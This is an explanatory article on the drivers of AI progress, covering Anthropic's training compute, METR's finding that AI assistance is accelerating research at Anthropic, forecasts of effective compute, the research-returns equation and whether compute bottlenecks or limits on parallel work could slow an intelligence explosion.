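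Kaplan's article also contains Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家 reports that many took far less. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the models' compute have typically been too high, and algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

Anthropic had enough hardware for much larger runs. At the end of 2025 it was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half days. The hardware cost of a run of that size is around $125 million, little more than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

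The disclosure changes how the progress of the best models divides between A and C. GPT-4 took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP took at most about four times as much. If one of those models led the field in mid-2026, the training compute of leading models had grown by at most about 1.5× a year since GPT-4, compared with the usual trend of 4× to 5× a year.

Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate that algorithms and data contributed 3.5× a year, assuming that training compute grew 4× a year. If compute grew only 1.5× a year, the same method gives about 9×.

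Published benchmark fits would change in the same direction. If the recent models in a two-year dataset took only a third of the compute that researchers had assumed, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen faster by a factor of √3 a year. That would raise Ho and colleagues' central estimate from about 6× to 10× a year.

These are upper-end calculations. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, but the exceptions could include the largest and most capable. Other companies have trained bigger models, such as Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Any distillation from larger models would also make the smaller Claude models look more efficient than they are.

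Anthropic's researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so the company could not necessarily have made the same progress with fewer of them. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its larger investigation on 5 November. Its staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and employee surveys, and they conducted about 15 interviews.

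The main public result is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the report, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the data and puts the recent pace at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

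METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the interval suggests. It believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is valuable evidence because outsiders could not have established it. The remaining possible causes are better algorithms, better data and changes in how Anthropic uses its compute. METR thinks Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research is probably responsible for a majority of the speed-up today. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports the share as about 80 per cent. If so, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and all other factors together would have made it about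 1.1 times as fast.

The 80 per cent figure has weaker support than the 1.9. It relies partly on employees' accounts of their own productivity, which METR found hard to interpret. Employees described AI mostly as an assistant and said that it made few fully autonomous contributions. METR's researchers had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect their earlier opinions. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

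Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the roughly 100 pages METR wrote. METR could still publish its conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint on uncutnews.ch, includes METR's warning that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

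Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, so it had a financial interest in evidence of rapid progress, but it did not control METR's conclusions.

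### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The estimated trend depends on which models are included. With only the public models, the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new and more capable class of model, followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible. It also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier reports.

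dprkay favours a mixture of the two. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches the scores well. Part of the gain since October 2025 would then come from a one-time step up to a new class of model, and the lasting acceleration would be smaller than METR's central estimate, though still within its interval.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Progress at the frontier had roughly doubled in speed once before, in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding assistants for that acceleration, since they were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Their progress doubled in speed about a year later, and the change is visible in public benchmark data as well as in AECI. nostalgebraist therefore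 asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

On this account, each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. METR partly agrees, saying that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. But its finding about compute doesn't settle the question, because a company can get much more out of reinforcement learning through better methods and better practice tasks without increasing its training compute any faster.

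Opinions have also shifted with the evidence. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. METR later had months more data and the scores of unreleased models. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at about 29 points a year, as OpenAI's rose steadily after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate should increase further as the assistants improve.

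The effect on A could be very large. Ho and colleagues' capability equation assumes that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing 15× a year, progress 1.9 times as fast would mean growth of 15^1.9, or about 170× a year. With training compute still growing 5× a year, algorithms and data would contribute 34×. At the ends of METR's interval, they would contribute 12× and about 390×.

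Part of that gain probably isn't effective compute in the usual sense. AECI consists largely of Anthropic's own tests of well-specified tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. A model can also raise its score by using more compute per answer. If a third of the increase in points per year came from such sources, the acceleration would be 1.6 instead of 1.9, and algorithms and data would contribute about 15× a year.

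## Forecasting models that combine the drivers

Forecasters predict effective compute by multiplying assumed growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed total growth of about 2.5× a year, while later measurements suggest at least 12×. In newer models, each driver can also speed up the others. If AI systems take over AI research, progress could in principle keep accelerating without more chips, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it would.

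### Three forecasts and their rates

Cotra's report on "biological anchors" forecast when a developer could afford to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute this would take from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. The forecast date was when a developer could afford that much effective compute.

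Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years. She also assumed that hardware price-performance would double every two and a half years and that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years.

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that growth in training compute would add about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute, and better algorithms another half. Aschenbrenner counted the gains from turning chatbots into agents separately.

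| Driver | Cotra, growth per year | Aschenbrenner, growth per year | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 1.4× | Not separate | 2.4×–3× |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.3× | Not separate | 1.3×–1.5× |
| Training compute | 1.9× | 3.2× | 4×–5× |
| Algorithms and data (A) | 1.3×–1.4× | 3.2× | 3×–10× |
| Effective compute | 2.4×–2.6× | 10× | 12×–50× |

Cotra's hardware rate was about right, and the $1 billion figure for 2025 was not too low, since Grok 4 cost around $500 million. The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Ten years of progress cut the compute needed for a given result about 16-fold at Cotra's rate, but 59,000-fold at 3× a year. According to the Epoch AI newsletter essay, this error may have made Cotra's median date, around 2050, more than a decade too late. Cotra had lowered the estimate of algorithmic progress partly because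 benchmarks can exaggerate it.

Aschenbrenner's rate for compute, half an order of magnitude a year, fits the largest runs well. It predicts a 15-fold increase between the releases of GPT-4 and Grok 4, and the actual increase was about 19-fold. The rate fits Anthropic's models much less well. It predicts more than 40 times GPT-4's compute by mid-2026, but most of that year's Claude models used at most four times GPT-4's compute. Algorithms made up the difference, so a forecast of total effective compute could be roughly right even if its split between drivers is wrong.

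Tom Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" model has no column in the table because its rates change from year to year. In that model, progress in hardware and algorithms depends on how much research goes into each. AI systems do more of the research as they improve, so all the growth rates can rise.

### How the drivers feed one another

A developer with more compute can run more experiments, which help it find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

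Better algorithms then make spending more worthwhile and lead to better products. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues note that developers get most of their money from investors, so expected sales matter as well as actual ones.

Demand for AI also gives chip companies more money for research. This loop is slower than the one through algorithms, because new chips require years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

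In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated several of these loops together. When AI did all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result means only that growth would keep accelerating until it reached a limit the model leaves out.

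### The research equation

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s for technology in general:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. Economists usually assume it is below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in scaling laws, measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises. If both exponents are 1, doubling A halves its growth rate unless research effort also doubles.

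A grows at a steady rate when the two effects cancel:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging this gives the returns parameter r:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Growth rates here are logarithms of the yearly factors. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort leads to two doublings of A. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the growth rates of A and research effort without knowing λ or β.

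### Why r above 1 means acceleration

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If A doubles because models need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, or R = k × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, so r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates even if no chips or human researchers are added. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains.

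It is less certain that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A when A measures training efficiency, as it does in most estimates, because more efficient training improves the researchers without adding to their number. Chan and colleagues assume that the proportionality still holds, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

Their example uses averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

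A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

The example also leaves out the jump in research effort when AI first replaces human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a day of human research takes an AI model 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* therefore predicts much faster progress after full automation, whether or not it then accelerates further.

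### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of r and adds one of its own, based mainly on the falling cost of running language models.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
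| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Several fields | | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Research effort is hard to measure, and the higher estimate for language models uses the number of people who published papers in the field. If papers from neighbouring fields also drove progress, and those fields grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong.

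The rate of algorithmic progress matters just as much, because it is the numerator of r. The next table shows r for four rates. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4× a year since late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, which includes compute as well as staff, grows 3× a year.

| Growth of A per year | r if research effort grows 2.4× a year | r if research effort grows 3× a year |
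|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6× | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Many calculations of r use the 2024 estimate of 3× a year. In its newsletter essay, Epoch AI prefers 10× and expects r to rise several-fold as a result. But the formula uses logarithms, so r would rise only to about 2.1 times its old value.

The two growth rates must also come from the same period. If algorithms have improved faster since 2024 because AI systems do more of the research, R has grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Combining a recent rate for A with an old one for R would make r too high.

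Growth in training compute can also inflate r, because the equation treats gains from larger training runs as the result of researchers' work. If new methods alone account for only about 1.6× a year, r is well below 1.

### Better researchers or more of them

The research equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. It implies that some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this by dividing research into tasks and setting two conditions for acceleration:

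- Efficiency, the research that a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI has already mastered, must improve fast enough. Otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.
- Capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, must also grow fast enough. Otherwise the remaining human tasks hold everything up.

Each condition has its own r, and both values must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The second is based on the growth of AI agents' time horizons. Given how task lengths vary, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

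In simulations that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. The ranges are partly a matter of judgement, so this figure is not the probability that progress will accelerate by itself. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

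### How much each improvement speeds up research

Current AI systems do only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and take r to be 1. A 1 per cent increase in A raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, that improvement must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065).

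The actual figure was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at that launch, each point added 9 per cent to their productivity (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. If the true gain was 1.6-fold, as Ryan Greenblatt estimated in spring 2026, each point added 3 per cent.

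The 15 per cent threshold also depends on r. If A grows 10× a year instead of 3×, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. The employees' figure would then be high enough, but Greenblatt's would not. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase as AI systems take over more of the work.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop. They find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

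Forecasters in a small METR study in August 2025 were more doubtful. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) gave 8 per cent. METR has since found that benchmark scores at Anthropic are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which makes a tripling seem more likely.

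### Whether experiments limit progress

The main objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. A million AI researchers could think of far more experiments than a fixed number of chips could run. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are.

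Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes an example with an elasticity of about 0.7, a value that economists have measured for labour and machinery in US manufacturing. If labour and compute start out equally important, research effort relative to today's is

(0.5 × K^(−0.4) + 0.5 × L^(−0.4))^(−2.5)

where K and L are compute and labour as multiples of their current amounts. With K fixed at 1 and unlimited labour, the second term vanishes and the result is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6. Progress could therefore never be more than about six times as fast as today.

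Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. With compute measured in FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the scale of the company's largest models. On that estimate, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

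On the second view, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they also make the largest training runs more powerful by the same factor, so the experiments have to grow to match. Progress could accelerate by itself only if new ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too poor to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute. The elasticity would change if that ratio varied over time, though not if it were constant at a different value. The second result is especially fragile because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

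AI researchers might also need fewer large experiments if they chose them more carefully or extrapolated better from small ones, although small experiments can be misleading.

Another objection is that the best algorithms may need larger training runs to be useful, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing, and that they would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs if it stopped growing. Forethought adds that past progress at small scales may be a poor guide to what researchers could discover with today's much larger amounts of compute.

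Training runs of three months or more also delay each new generation of models. Developers can avoid part of the delay by improving an existing model with more post-training, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this can improve a model. Anson Ho, who wrote the newsletter essay for Epoch AI, expects compute to be a strong constraint, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from algorithms and data in a single year at about 15 per cent.

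### Dividing research among many workers

Even with enough chips, a huge workforce may not be able to divide up the research. The usual equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and learn from the results before trying the next ones.

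Trammell therefore limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the workforce or the ability to divide and combine its work. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the second limit. There are three possible outcomes once AI does the research:

- If the ability to divide work improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but later.
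- If it improves only fast enough for steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing further acceleration.

AI systems have some advantages over people here. New copies start with everything the original has learned, and they can share code and results instantly. But copies of a current model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people.

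This matters most for forecasts like Chan and colleagues' example, in which A rises about 500-fold and the workforce, which starts in the millions, grows in proportion. Nobody has measured how well AI research can be divided among that many workers. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. The point at which extra agents stop helping would show the limit for that problem.

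### If chip purchases slow down

The same equations can show what happens if investment weakens. Suppose training compute has been growing 5× a year and A 3× a year. Companies then stop increasing their spending on chips, and training compute grows 1.5× a year from better hardware alone.

If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, effective compute grows 4.5× a year instead of 15×. On a logarithmic scale, that is 56 per cent of the old rate, so progress that used to take three years takes 5.4 years. If algorithmic efficiency had been growing 10× a year, the rate would fall only to 69 per cent of its old value.

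Algorithms would probably slow down too, because the compute available for experiments would also grow more slowly. For a rough estimate, assume that

research effort = (experiment compute)^0.4 × (staff)^0.6

With these exponents, a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces research effort 2.5-fold. If experiment compute grew 5× a year and staff 2.4×, research effort grew 3.2× a year, and r must have been 0.94 for A to grow 3× a year. If experiment compute growth slows to 1.5× a year, research effort grows 2.0× a year and A eventually grows 1.9× a year. The last row of the table assumes companies also cut hiring, so staff grows only 1.2× a year.

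| Case | Training compute | Algorithms and data (A) | Effective compute | Share of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% |
| Only chip purchases slow | 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 56% |
| Experiments slow too | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.9× | 39% |
| Hiring slows as well | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.9× | 24% |

A's growth would fall to these rates over several years. Companies could delay the fall by moving chips from final training runs to experiments. The fall could also come sooner, because any part of A's growth that depends on larger training runs would shrink as soon as those runs grew more slowly.

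AI researchers could offset much of the loss, since better algorithms would let the existing chips run more AI researchers. Whether they could restore the old pace depends on how well they can replace experiments. If the elasticity is near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second result, research can grow no faster than the number of large experiments, so extra AI researchers would make little difference.
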